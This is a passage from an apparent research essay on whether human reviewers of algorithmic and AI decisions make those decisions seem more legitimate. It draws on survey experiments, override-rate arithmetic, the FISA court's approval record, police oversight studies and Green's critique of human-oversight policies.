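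Respondents answered on five-point scales. The table compares both uses of AI with politicians deciding alone. The last column is calculated from the differences. It shows the share of the politicians' advantage over the AI system that remained when politicians passed the system's suggestions.

| What respondents rated | AI alone | Politicians pass AI suggestions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part | −0.49 | −0.26 | 47% |
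| Quality of the process | −0.35 | −0.07 | 80% |
| Likelihood of reaching the budget's goals | −0.22 | −0.08 | 63% |
| Agreement with the decision | −0.35 | 0.03 | 107% |

People rated the AI system alone below politicians alone on all four measures. They rated politicians who passed its suggestions clearly lower than politicians alone only on citizens' chance to take part, where politicians alone also scored low, averaging 1.90 out of 5. When rating the quality of the process, people did not clearly distinguish between politicians who worked out the budget themselves and politicians who approved the system's.

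Starke and Lünich also asked how large a role politicians had played. The average rating was 4.45 when politicians decided alone, 3.41 when they passed the system's suggestions and 2.63 when the system decided alone. This puts the joint arrangement about 43% of the way from the system alone to politicians alone. If credit for the process rose in proportion to the politicians' role, the joint arrangement would have kept about 43% of the politicians' advantage over the system, but it kept an estimated 80%.

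That slightly favours the view that a human's presence is enough. A rough calculation from the published p-values gives the 80% figure a 95% interval of about 30% to well over 100%. These shares also differ from the retained share because they come from a comparison with politicians who had no AI system, so they combine the effect of giving politicians less to do with the effect of adding a program.

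The 2.63 is surprising because the AI system decided by itself in that version. Respondents still thought politicians had played some role, perhaps because they know that politicians run the European Union. This belief could make the gain from adding a reviewer look too small, as could the powerless official in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's "machine alone" procedure.

### Managers who decide and managers who confirm

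The right role for a human may depend on the task. Nagtegaal (2021), in *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, asked 109 public employees in the Netherlands and 126 in the United Kingdom about decisions managers make about their staff. Université Laval's *La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale*, a summary of the study in French, gives setting an employee's daily expenses allowance as an example of a simple decision and assessing performance as a complex one.

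For simple decisions, employees thought the procedure was fairer when an algorithm decided. They saw managers as subjective and biased, and the algorithm as objective. For complex decisions, they preferred a manager, with or without an algorithm, to an algorithm alone. Managers can use emotional intelligence to judge someone's work, but that matters less when deciding an expenses allowance.

According to Université Laval, employees also liked having a manager confirm the algorithm's decision, even when the decision was simple. Together with their preference for an algorithm over a manager, this suggests that giving the reviewer more power could make review less welcome for decisions such as expenses claims. These claims require little judgment, so a manager who decides them can introduce favouritism without adding much insight. A manager who only confirms the result can still notice that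 the program has the wrong city.

However, the study does not clearly separate deciding from having a veto. Nagtegaal writes of adding an algorithm to a manager's decision-making, which sounds like a system that advises. But a manager who confirms an algorithm's decision seems more like someone with a veto, and employees could have pictured either arrangement.

Another difference is that each Dutch employee rated a simple and a complex decision under only one arrangement, while the British employees rated every arrangement. This matters because, according to Yurrita and colleagues, combining a manager with an algorithm helped with complex decisions only when people could compare the alternatives, and an employee who gets a performance rating seldom sees how another office would have produced it.

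The Dutch experiment was small, so it could easily have missed a moderate preference for one kind of manager. If its participants were spread evenly over three arrangements (algorithm, manager, or both), each had about 36 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. All the participants did office or customer service work, so teachers or nurses might answer differently.

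### Supervision and decision in the same study

The kiosk experiment by Aljuneidi and colleagues compared a human who supervises with one who decides. Participants used the kiosk for a low-stakes task, renewing an identity card, and a much higher-stakes one, applying for social housing. Depending on the group, the AI system acted alone, acted under human supervision, or advised a human who decided.

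The researchers found no statistically significant effects. With only about 14 people in each of three groups (43 in total), the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than one standard deviation. It could have missed a real preference for the human who decides, even one several times larger than the effect of more human work in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment.

In the interviews, people valued human involvement but wanted oversight to be meaningful rather than symbolic. They wanted to explain their circumstances to someone before the decision, and to talk to someone again afterwards if they needed to appeal. These wishes concern more than who makes the final decision. An official who hears about an applicant's circumstances and advises the system might satisfy the first wish, while one who decides from the file alone would not.

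What people say they want in interviews or surveys can differ from what changes their ratings. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% used surveys, while only 12.4% used survey experiments.

One survey separates the two roles. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked people in Switzerland how best to make seven kinds of decision, including setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing patients and releasing prisoners. They surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two waves, and 96% of the second group had heard of it.

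Under "AI decision with human oversight", the system could decide, "but a human should always check the decision and intervene if necessary". Under "AI-assisted human decision", a human should decide after the system advises on the best choice. The table gives average support across the seven decisions, weighted to match the Swiss population.

| Preferred arrangement | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points |
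|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 7.90% | 6.67% | −1.23 |
| AI decision with human oversight | 29.98% | 26.07% | −3.91 |
| AI-assisted human decision | 42.08% | 40.61% | −1.47 |
| Human only | 18.04% | 25.52% | 7.48 |
| Don't know | 2.00% | 1.14% | −0.86 |

In both waves, more people wanted the human to decide with advice than wanted the human to check the system's decision. The share who thought a human should make the decision, including those who wanted no AI at all, rose from 60% to 66%.

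Support for AI decisions with human oversight fell significantly, while the fall for AI-assisted human decisions was too small to distinguish from zero. This does not prove that oversight lost more support, because one fall can be significant and another not, even when the two barely differ. Here they differ by 2.4 points. Still, the pattern suggests that support is more fragile when the human only checks the decision. Baumann and colleagues combine the two answers in some results because they consider them conceptually similar, but this would hide any such difference.

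The survey measures only the totals in each wave, so it cannot show who changed their mind. People who had favoured oversight may have switched to wanting only humans, or they may have switched to assistance while others switched from assistance to only humans. It also cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, because there was no comparable group of Swiss people who had not heard about ChatGPT.

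The kind of decision mattered a great deal. In 2023, about 40% of respondents wanted only humans to decide on matters such as hiring, diagnosing patients, stopping a therapy and releasing prisoners. They preferred this to either kind of shared decision, though some might still accept a program's diagnosis if a doctor had checked it.

The oversight answer also describes a fairly strong reviewer, who looks at every decision and steps in when something is wrong, so support for it cannot count as support for nominal review. A reviewer who has the same veto but checks only one case in a hundred would not fit the description respondents chose.

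### An assurance that humans are in the loop

Public bodies usually tell people much less than the Swiss survey did. Naomi Aoki (2021), in *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop" for public trust in artificial intelligence*, tested a general promise of human involvement in an online experiment in Japan about using AI to prepare care plans for people who need nursing care. Telling people that humans would still be in the decision loop increased their trust.

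The promise is true when a care manager writes the plan with a program's advice, but an agency could also make it when the manager has a veto and no time to use it. Aoki's result is good evidence that the promise increases trust, but we can't tell from it which kind of manager people had in mind. Aoki also measured trust rather than procedural fairness.

A more recent American experiment has the same gap. In December 2024, the political scientist Ana Bracic and colleagues asked 3,000 adults to choose between medical visits that used AI. Wadley, in *The algorithm will see you now?*, reports that a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit. AI that performed as well as specialists or better raised the likelihood by up to 32.5%. Respondents also favoured systems with official approval or certification from a hospital.

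So the gain from having a clinician was more than half the largest gain from performance. But Nicholson Price, one of the researchers, warned that hospitals should not assume clinicians will always have the time or skill to oversee AI during each visit. Respondents could reasonably have imagined a clinician who had both. An accurate description of a busy hospital might produce a gain smaller than 18.4%, but the experiment doesn't show how much smaller.

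### A doctor who looks first

Even a human with full authority can lose trust by relying on a program. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues ran two experiments in Germany in which a doctor always made the final diagnosis. Participants imagined being the patient in four eye consultations, including an emergency with a detached retina and a follow-up for glaucoma. Each participant read about only one kind of AI support across all four.

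The first experiment had 489 participants. The doctor had either no AI support, a program that highlighted features in images of the eye, or a program that also suggested a diagnosis for the doctor to review. The table shows average ratings of the two programs on seven-point scales.

| What participants rated | Program highlights features | Program also suggests a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the medical decisions | 5.37 | 5.00 |
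| Trustworthiness of the doctor | 5.40 | 4.93 |
| Feeling that their individual case was neglected | 2.93 | 3.24 |
| Willingness to follow the advice | 5.62 | 5.42 |

The differences were statistically significant on the first three measures, but not on willingness to follow the advice. The doctor could reject the diagnosis in every case, so a loss of formal authority cannot explain the loss of trust. People seem to have doubted how independently the doctor would use that authority.

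The second experiment, with 570 people, tested this directly by varying when the doctor saw the program's output. Some doctors looked at the patient's images and the output together, while others assessed the images themselves before seeing the output. A suggested diagnosis lowered trust compared with highlighted images when the doctor saw everything together, but not when the doctor had assessed the images first.

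In open comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, and they indicated that they would trust an independent doctor more. This fits the preference that Lyons and colleagues found for a reviewer who can decide afresh. The doctor made the final decision in every version of the experiment, so participants were responding to the description of what the doctor did, and not only to the doctor's authority to decide.

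The result is evidence against the simple view that a doctor's presence is enough, since the same doctor was present throughout. But even the lower trust rating, 5.00 in the first experiment, was well above the midpoint of the scale, so participants still had considerable trust in a doctor who relied on the program. Neither the first experiment nor the others tested a program that diagnosed without a doctor, so we cannot tell how much of that trust came from the doctor's presence.

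A doctor who examines the images, forms a view and then checks it against a program has gone through the case twice. Participants may have trusted the doctor who looked first because that doctor was independent, or because going through the case twice seemed more thorough.

### Time on the case and time in the queue

Schaffernak and colleagues varied the order of the doctor's steps, but their descriptions did not include how long the steps took. The other experiments above also left out how long the reviewer spent on each case and how many cases each reviewer handled. These experiments therefore give no direct estimate of how perceived legitimacy changes when people learn that a reviewer had ten seconds.

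In their loan experiment, Lyons and colleagues varied how long the applicant waited for the result of a review, and people preferred a short wait. That wait is different from the time a reviewer spends on the file, which may be under a minute even when the applicant waits weeks.

Spending more time on each file can make people wait longer for a review. The official who gets 100 new files a day and has time to read 21 leaves 79 more people waiting every evening. Halving the reading time to ten minutes would let the official read 42, so the queue would grow more slowly, but each person would get less attention. People who say they want a fast review may want a shorter wait and still object to a shorter reading. If participants in an experiment are told only that "the review takes two days", their answers can't show whether they are judging the wait or the reading time.

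*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, by Emir Efendić and colleagues (2020), provides the closest evidence on speed itself. In seven studies with 1,928 people in total, participants judged slow predictions to be less accurate than fast ones when they came from an algorithm, but more accurate when they came from a human. In both cases, participants took slowness as a sign of effort. Because they thought prediction was hard for humans but easy for algorithms, they took effort as a sign of quality only in humans.

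If this carries over to review, an agency would do best to describe its program as fast and its reviewer as unhurried. A reviewer who spent a second on each file would look careless, even though the same speed makes a program look competent. But the human in these studies made predictions without a program's answer to start from, and people might accept that a reviewer needs less time to confirm an obvious result than to work it out.

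People may also judge a quick reviewer differently depending on what the reviewer decides. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013) asked people about two men who each found a wallet full of cash. One decided quickly what to do with it, and the other thought for a long time. People took the quick decision as a sign that the man had felt no doubt, so they thought worse of him than of the slower man when both kept the money, and better of him when both handed it in.

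If that pattern holds, patients would resent a refusal signed in a second more than one a doctor had thought hard about, but would hardly mind an approval signed in a second. Medicare wants approvals made automatically and refusals reviewed by a clinician, which would suit these patients. An experiment on review time would then have to include both outcomes and measure the effect separately for each, because the average effect could be near zero even if time mattered a great deal to the people who were refused.

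Such a study would also have to state the review time in a way people can judge without a comparison. Most people can tell that ten seconds is too short to read a medical file, but few know whether seven minutes is generous for a parking permit or whether 60 cases a day is a heavy load. Separate groups could read that the reviewer spent ten seconds, ten minutes or an hour on the case, with the applicant's wait fixed at one week. Half of each group could read that the reviewer decides, and the other half that the reviewer may only comment. If people rated an hour's review by someone who can only comment as more legitimate than a ten-second review by someone who decides, they would be giving more weight to attention than to power.

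## Does it matter how often the reviewer changes the outcome?

A reviewer with full authority and an hour for each file may still leave every result unchanged. Publishing the override rate would show this, but readers couldn't tell from a low rate alone whether the program was good or the reviewer was idle.

### The same rate from good and bad review

Suppose that each decision has two possible outcomes, such as approving or refusing a claim. The program errs in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share d of those errors and wrongly changes a share f of the correct results. The override rate, r, and the share of cases that are still wrong after review are then:

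r = ed + (1 − e)f

remaining error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The table works through three invented examples of 1,000 cases each.

| Program and reviewer | Program's errors | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate program, careful reviewer | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Poor program, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 180 |
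| Fairly accurate program, interfering reviewer | 50 | 20 | 190 | 21% | 220 |

Each of the three reviewers corrects 20 errors. The careful reviewer and the inattentive one have the same override rate, but the careful one leaves no errors and the inattentive one leaves 180. The interfering reviewer overrides about ten times as often, but only 20 of those 210 changes are right, so the error rate rises from 5% to 22%. Someone who saw only the override rate could mistake this for independent judgment. When there are two possible outcomes, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

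A reviewer who changes outcomes may make them worse. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which adding a human increased the uptake of automated decision-making but made the decisions less accurate. If that result carries over to public agencies, adding a reviewer could win an agency approval while making its decisions worse.

People can interpret an override rate better if they also know how often the program errs. Combining the two formulas gives:

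remaining error = e + r − 2ed

The term ed is the share of all cases in which the reviewer corrects an error. It can't exceed e, because the reviewer can only correct errors that exist, or r, because every correction is an override. So the error rate after review must be between the difference of e and r and their sum. If a program errs in 20% of cases and the reviewer changes 2%, between 18% and 22% of results are wrong after review, however skilled the reviewer is. If the program errs in only 2% of cases, the same override rate leaves between 0% and 4% wrong.

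Agencies may not know the program's error rate, because measuring it requires working out the right answer to a sample of cases without relying on the program or the reviewer. Without the error rate, people have to interpret the override rate using what they already believe about the program. Those who trust it could reasonably take a 2% override rate as a sign that it works, while those who distrust it could take the same rate as a sign that the reviewer approves everything. If the two groups were about equal in size, publishing the override rate might leave the average rating unchanged even though it had changed many people's minds.

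### A court that approved 99.97% of requests

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether American agencies may carry out secret surveillance to gather intelligence, and it hears only the government's side. Its judges refused eleven of the 33,900 requests that agencies submitted between 1979 and 2012 (Clarke 2014, *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*). Many journalists, legal scholars and members of Congress concluded from this record that the court was failing to do its job.

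Clarke argues that the approval rate is poor evidence of this because agencies choose which requests to submit. A request takes time and puts their reputation at risk, and after thousands of rulings the government's lawyers know what the judges will accept. The judges also give a preliminary view before the final application, which lets the lawyers improve a weak request or drop it. Over three months in 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. If those changes counted as overrides, the override rate would be about 24% instead of 0.03%.

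Other American courts approve similar requests almost as often. They granted 99.93% of 50,419 applications for criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012 and, in one year, 760 of 763 requests to delay telling people about a search. Clarke thinks this supports the explanation, but accepts that those courts could be failing in the same way.

The court's own presiding judge supplied the 24.4% figure, with little detail about the changes. *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026) reports that James Boasberg, a former presiding judge, made a similar defence in March 2026, saying that the judges often require agencies to modify their requests. Both judges had an interest in defending the court, but they were also among the few people who could have seen the changes.

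A company can learn from its reviewers' corrections, even though the program it runs doesn't hold back weak cases to avoid embarrassment. Suppose reviewers reverse 100 of the program's first 1,000 refusals, and the company fixes the rules behind those mistakes. If reviewers then reverse only ten of the next 1,000, the override rate has fallen from 10% to 1% because the review worked. Someone who saw only the later rate could easily think the reviewers were doing nothing.

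The public may have been more forgiving of the surveillance court than its critics were. Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) surveyed 2,002 adults by phone in July 2013, about a month after the *Wall Street Journal* article that Clarke cites for the court's record. The survey asked whether people would favour the government collecting data about phone calls or emails, and varied the description at random. Support was 12 points higher when the description included the words "with court approval", and nine points higher when it mentioned anti-terrorism efforts.

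The interviewers did not mention the court's approval rate, and many respondents had probably never heard of it or of this particular court. The 12-point gain from mentioning court approval is therefore another estimate of how much a reviewer adds to support when people don't know its record. Mentioning court approval should have added little if the press coverage had convinced people that the court approved everything. The gain also measures support for a policy more than perceived legitimacy, and only 41% supported the policy even under its most popular description.

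### Complaints that rarely succeed

No published experiment appears to measure perceived legitimacy after people learn how often a human overrides an automated system, how often a court reverses decisions, or how often appeals against content moderation succeed. A study of ombudsmen or a very recent paper could be an exception.

Existing experiments vary facts other than how often the reviewer changes the outcome. Waldman and Martin told participants how often the program erred, but not how often the overseer corrected it. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) asked people to judge Facebook's decisions about posts, and varied whether a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a "digital jury" had made them. It did not test how people would react to learning that a panel reversed one algorithmic decision in fifty.

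The nearest evidence on a disclosed rate comes from residents' complaints against police officers. *Management of Police Misconduct Investigations*, an unfinished draft by Ba, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), reports that between 2015 and 2020 investigators upheld 9.9% of allegations in New York City, 11.6% in Chicago and 13.5% in Philadelphia. A resident who makes an allegation is asking investigators to find against an officer, so these figures resemble the success rate of appeals.

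Residents of each city rated their trust in the police and other institutions from 1 to 4. They then read accurate statistics about local complaints, including the number that investigators had upheld and the number that had led to a warning or suspension, and rated their trust again. The draft also reports a national sample. The last column below shows the change in trust in the police minus the change in trust in Congress.

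| Sample | Change in trust in the police | Change in trust in Congress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | −0.13 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Chicago | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Philadelphia | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| National | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.13 |

Trust in the police fell in every sample, though the fall in Chicago was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). Congress is a useful comparison because it doesn't investigate complaints against local officers. Where trust in Congress also fell, as in Philadelphia, people may have become gloomier about government in general or may have answered differently the second time. In New York and the national sample, trust in Congress hardly changed and trust in the police fell furthest. But the national sample also had statistically significant falls in trust in the courts (0.10 points) and in mayors (0.04 points). In New York, trust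 in the courts and trust in the military each fell by about 0.05 points, but neither fall was quite significant.

The larger fall in trust in the police somewhat supports the view that people discount review that rarely achieves anything. But respondents also learned how many complaints residents made and what they were about, which alone could have lowered their trust. No group read about a high success rate, so the results can't show that the low rate caused the fall. The questions were also about trust in the police, whereas perceived legitimacy is about whether people think the investigators decided properly.

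Ba and colleagues also found that detailed accounts of how investigators handled complaints produced more positive views than the overall figures did. This hints that people give credit for visible work on a case even when few complaints succeed. If so, an agency with a low override rate might lose less trust if it published that rate alongside examples of what its reviewers do. Their paper is a draft with some results still to be added, so the final findings could differ.

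### Following the program or departing from it

Fear of blame may make an official less likely to override a program. Suppose a judge releases a defendant against a program's advice, and the defendant commits another crime. The program's score is on the record, and the judge has to explain why they ignored it. If the program had recommended release, the judge could point to the score instead. Some legal scholars have worried that this would push judges to agree with programs they doubt.

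Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public assigns blame this way. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver later killed a pedestrian in another accident. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation, which the judge followed, or prison, which the judge rejected. Participants then rated how much they blamed the judge.

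The first experiment combined two American samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. On a scale converted to 0–100, a judge who followed the algorithm received about 9 points more blame than one who decided alone, and a judge who rejected its advice received about 6 points more. These two increases did not differ significantly in statistical terms. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge.

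Advice from a probation officer raised blame by a similar amount, so the increase had little to do with algorithms. People may expect more of a judge who had help. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have reacted to the wording, because the versions with advice contained details that the version with the judge alone did not.

In a second experiment with 1,423 people, they compared only a judge alone, a judge who followed the algorithm and a judge who rejected its advice. The effects went in the same direction but were smaller, and neither was statistically significant. Across both experiments, following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame, and judges who rejected its advice were not detectably blamed more than those who followed it. A reviewer who approves everything to avoid public blame is therefore probably mistaken. Reviewers may have better reason to fear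 their managers, as the Polish counsellors did when the software recorded every change they made.

Reactions to an override depended on how much people trusted experts. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, those with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least did. People with little trust in experts seem to have thought the judge was justified in ignoring the algorithm, even though someone died as a result. A high override rate could divide the public in the same way, with some people seeing a watchful reviewer and others seeing one who ignores good advice.

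The second experiment also gives limited support to the idea that people expect a decision-maker to exercise discretion. When a judge agreed with the algorithm, participants were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and those who said so blamed the judge more. Their comments included "they hold the office". This belief explained about two-thirds of the effect of agreement on blame, which is only about 1.7 points out of 100. Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of the analysis is not very robust.

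### A board that contradicts the police chief

When a reviewer disagrees openly, people may lose trust in both sides. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Does civilian oversight impact police legitimacy?*, asked 2,503 American adults about an investigation into a police officer who had sworn at, used a taser on or fired a gun at a suspect. The police chief found the officer's actions either appropriate or inappropriate. In some versions, a civilian review board also investigated and either agreed or disagreed with the chief.

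People then rated how much they trusted the chief to decide fairly in future, on a five-point scale. The table compares each version with a board to the version in which the chief reached the same conclusion alone.

| What the board did | Change in trust in the chief |
|---|---|
| Agreed that there was no misconduct | 0.12, not statistically significant |
| Agreed that there was misconduct | None detected |
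| Found misconduct after the chief had found none | −0.35 |
| Found no misconduct after the chief had found some | −0.41 |

Trust in the board was also lower when the two disagreed. It was 0.15 points lower when the board alone found misconduct than when both found none, and 0.38 points lower when the board alone found no misconduct than when both found some. In a disagreement, most Democrats sided with whichever had found misconduct, and most Republicans with whichever had not.

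On average, adding a board did not make people more confident that the investigation had been fair. The estimated gain was 0.03 points with a standard error of 0.045, so a gain of more than about 0.12 points is unlikely. The average includes both boards that agreed and boards that disagreed, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. The board did increase confidence among people who strongly disliked the police. These people probably had the most doubts about an investigation without a board.

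These results count against the simplest version of the presence view, since an independent reviewer who agreed with the chief added almost nothing. They also count against an agency's expectation that a high override rate will reassure people. The public can see from each override that the reviewer is paying attention, but also that the program got something wrong. If a reviewer overturns 15% of the program's decisions under review, the program may look unreliable, and people could trust the reviewer more but the program's decisions less.

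However, a disagreement between a board and a chief isn't quite an override. Respondents read two conflicting findings about the same officer and weren't told which would count. When a reviewer overrides a program, the reviewer's answer replaces the program's, and the person affected gets only the corrected answer.

### One case and a thousand

We learn little about how often a reviewer disagrees with the program from seeing them agree once. A reviewer who overrides the program in 2% of cases agrees with it in 98%, and one who overrides it in 15% agrees in 85%, so either is likely to agree in any given case. A single override is much more informative, because the second reviewer is 7.5 times as likely to make one. This may partly explain why the board's agreement had so little effect on trust in the chief.

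In every version of the drunk driver case, the judge's choice led to a death, so participants who read that the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice knew that the override was a mistake. An override rate combines good and bad overrides, and most people who see it will never learn how many there were of each.

The judge was also more lenient than the algorithm, and a stranger was harmed as a result. Overrides at a benefits office or health insurer usually help the person who asked for the review, and everyone who pays in shares the cost. A patient who learns that doctors reverse 15% of refusals would probably think of other patients getting their treatment paid for. The courtroom evidence may therefore understate how popular overrides would be after a refusal like Nick van Terheyden's.

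Blaming a judge for a decision is also different from considering the decision illegitimate. Someone can blame a judge for a fatal mistake and still accept that the judge made the decision properly. A person who would forgive one judge for following an algorithm once might object to a court whose judges always follow it.

### The missing experiment

To answer this question, an experiment would need five versions of the same refused application. In the first, no human reviews the program's decisions. In the second, a human reviews them, but participants aren't told how often the reviewer changes them. In the other three, participants are told that the reviewer changed 0%, 2% or 15% of the last 1,000 decisions. Every reviewer should have the same formal authority to change any decision, so that only how often they use it varies.

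Each version should also come with one of two error rates for the program, such as 2% and 15%. The formulas above then limit how many mistakes can remain in 1,000 cases:

| Reviewer | Program wrong in 2% of cases | Program wrong in 15% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| None, or an override rate of 0% | 20 | 150 |
| Override rate of 2% | 0 to 40 | 130 to 170 |
| Override rate of 15% | 130 to 170 | 0 to 300 |

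A 15% override rate is most revealing when the program errs in only 2% of cases. In 1,000 cases, the program alone would make 20 mistakes. A reviewer who overrides 150 of those decisions can correct at most 20, which leaves at least 130 mistakes. People who simply take overrides as a sign of power would approve, because this reviewer is busy and independent, but those who work out the consequences would prefer to have no reviewer.

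The three views predict different patterns:

| View | Reviewer with a 0% rate, compared with no reviewer | Effect of raising the rate from 0% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| A human's presence is enough | Clearly more legitimate | Small, whatever the program's accuracy |
| Review without power is discounted | About the same, or less legitimate | Large gain, at least when the program often errs |
| Results and reasons matter more | About the same | Gain if people expect fewer mistakes, loss if they expect more |

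If results matter more, the program's error rate should also have a larger effect than anything about the reviewer. If people instead discount review by someone without power, it is less clear how they would judge the review of an accurate program. When the program errs in 2% of cases, people who want a reviewer to catch bad decisions should be satisfied with one who changes 2% of outcomes and worried by one who changes 15%. People who only want evidence that the reviewer isn't signing blindly may prefer the 15% rate whether or not the program is accurate.

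Ratings of a reviewer described without figures would show what people assume when an agency doesn't publish how often its reviewers change decisions. Suppose, with invented ratings on a seven-point scale, that people gave 4.6 to a program with no reviewer, 4.7 to one whose reviewer changed 0% of decisions, 4.8 to one with a 2% rate, 5.2 to one with a 15% rate, and 5.1 to one with a reviewer but no published rate. People given no rate would evidently have imagined an active reviewer, and an agency that published a true rate of 2% would lose 0.3 points. If the 15% rate counts as full review, a reviewer who never changed a decision would retain 0.1 of the 0.6-point gain from review, or about 17%.

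Publishing any number may make an agency look honest. The groups that aren't shown an override rate should therefore see some other figure, such as how many applications the office handles in a month. Otherwise the benefit of openness could hide part of the harm from a low override rate.

Each participant should see only one version, since real applicants do not see two override rates side by side. After rating how properly the office made the decision and whether people ought to accept it, participants should rate their trust in the program and in the reviewer separately, because the police experiment suggests that an override can affect the two differently. It would also help to ask what they thought the override rate meant. Two people might both give a 2% rate a middling score, one because the program seemed reliable and the other because any reviewer seemed better than none.

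The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For a comparison of two groups, the usual approximation is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the true difference between the averages. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found a gap of 0.20 points between a machine alone and an official who sometimes looks, and a gap of 0.36 points between that official and one who always looks. With a standard deviation of 1.55, detecting the first gap takes about 940 people per group, and detecting the second takes about 290.

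If the researchers averaged over the two error rates, they would need 940 people for each of the five kinds of review, or 4,700 in all. Testing whether an override rate matters more when the program makes more errors would take about 19,000 people, because detecting a 0.20-point difference between the reviewer's effects at the two error rates requires about 1,900 in each of the ten combinations.

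The share of the full reviewer's gain that a nominal reviewer retains is even harder to measure. If the true gains were 0.20 points for the nominal reviewer and 0.56 for the full one, groups of 940 would give a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 58%. Narrowing that to about ten percentage points either side would take about 4,500 people per group. An agency that only wants to know what it would lose by publishing its own override rate needs just two groups of 940, one that reads the rate and one that doesn't.

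## Is legitimacy deserved when the reviewer changes little?

Even a well-run experiment on override rates could measure only whether people accept a decision after nominal review, not whether they ought to. If people accept a decision more readily because someone reviewed it, even when the reviewer does little, an agency can win acceptance for its decisions without checking them any better.

### Trusting a doctor who only approves

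Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux make this argument in their In-Mind article with two imaginary hospitals that plan treatment using a program called DocBot. One hospital uses DocBot's plans as they are, while the other has doctors who review the plans and may change them. Many patients would probably trust the second hospital more, but whether they should depends on what its doctors add.

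Patients may think a diagnosis is more likely to be right because a doctor approved it, even if the approval made no difference to its accuracy. They may expect the doctor to explain a result that the doctor doesn't understand. They may also expect to be able to contest a diagnosis that the doctor has no authority to change. In each case, they trust the hospital to provide something it doesn't, and their trust makes it easier for hospitals to adopt DocBot.

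The argument is about false beliefs, so it doesn't apply to a patient who knows that a program made the diagnosis and still wants to hear it from a doctor.

In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, when participants read that the official only sometimes analysed cases, approval rose about a third as much as it did with full review. If an agency employed such officials but let people think they analysed every case, very roughly two-thirds of the approval it gained would be unwarranted. Some of the remaining third could also be mistaken, if people know how little the official does but overestimate how many errors that will catch.

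### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance and other documents on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". An agency can get round a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them.

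Green also argues that reviewers with real authority often do badly. People tend to defer to automated advice, and training reduces this tendency but doesn't eliminate it. When police in London checked matches from a live facial recognition system, they judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges regularly depart from a program's advice, but often to detain people it recommended releasing. They have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

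Green therefore thinks an agency should improve or stop using a program that needs frequent correction, rather than have reviewers override it more often. Requiring a human reviewer can give the agency a reason to keep a bad program.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis* is one of Green's main examples. The court had doubts about COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that can't change a sentence, while a score that can change one raises the court's original doubts again. The case is good evidence that a human's presence can satisfy a court, but Green doesn't measure whether the public felt the same false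 security.

Green also objects that human review shifts blame onto people with little control. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers investigated badly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

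Cigna's records fit this complaint. According to ProPublica, Cigna officials estimated in 2014 that adding a nerve test to the list the PXDX program used to flag claims would lead to more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. They then added the test. If the doctors signed whatever the program flagged, as former employees say, the officials had already decided those claims when they added the test.

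### More use and less accuracy

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova ran the experiment, summarised by Oxford Law Blogs, in which people used an algorithm more when there was a human in the loop, but accuracy fell. The 292 participants, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each of 20 pupils, such as favourite subject and family background. For each block of five pupils, they chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentile ranks on average.

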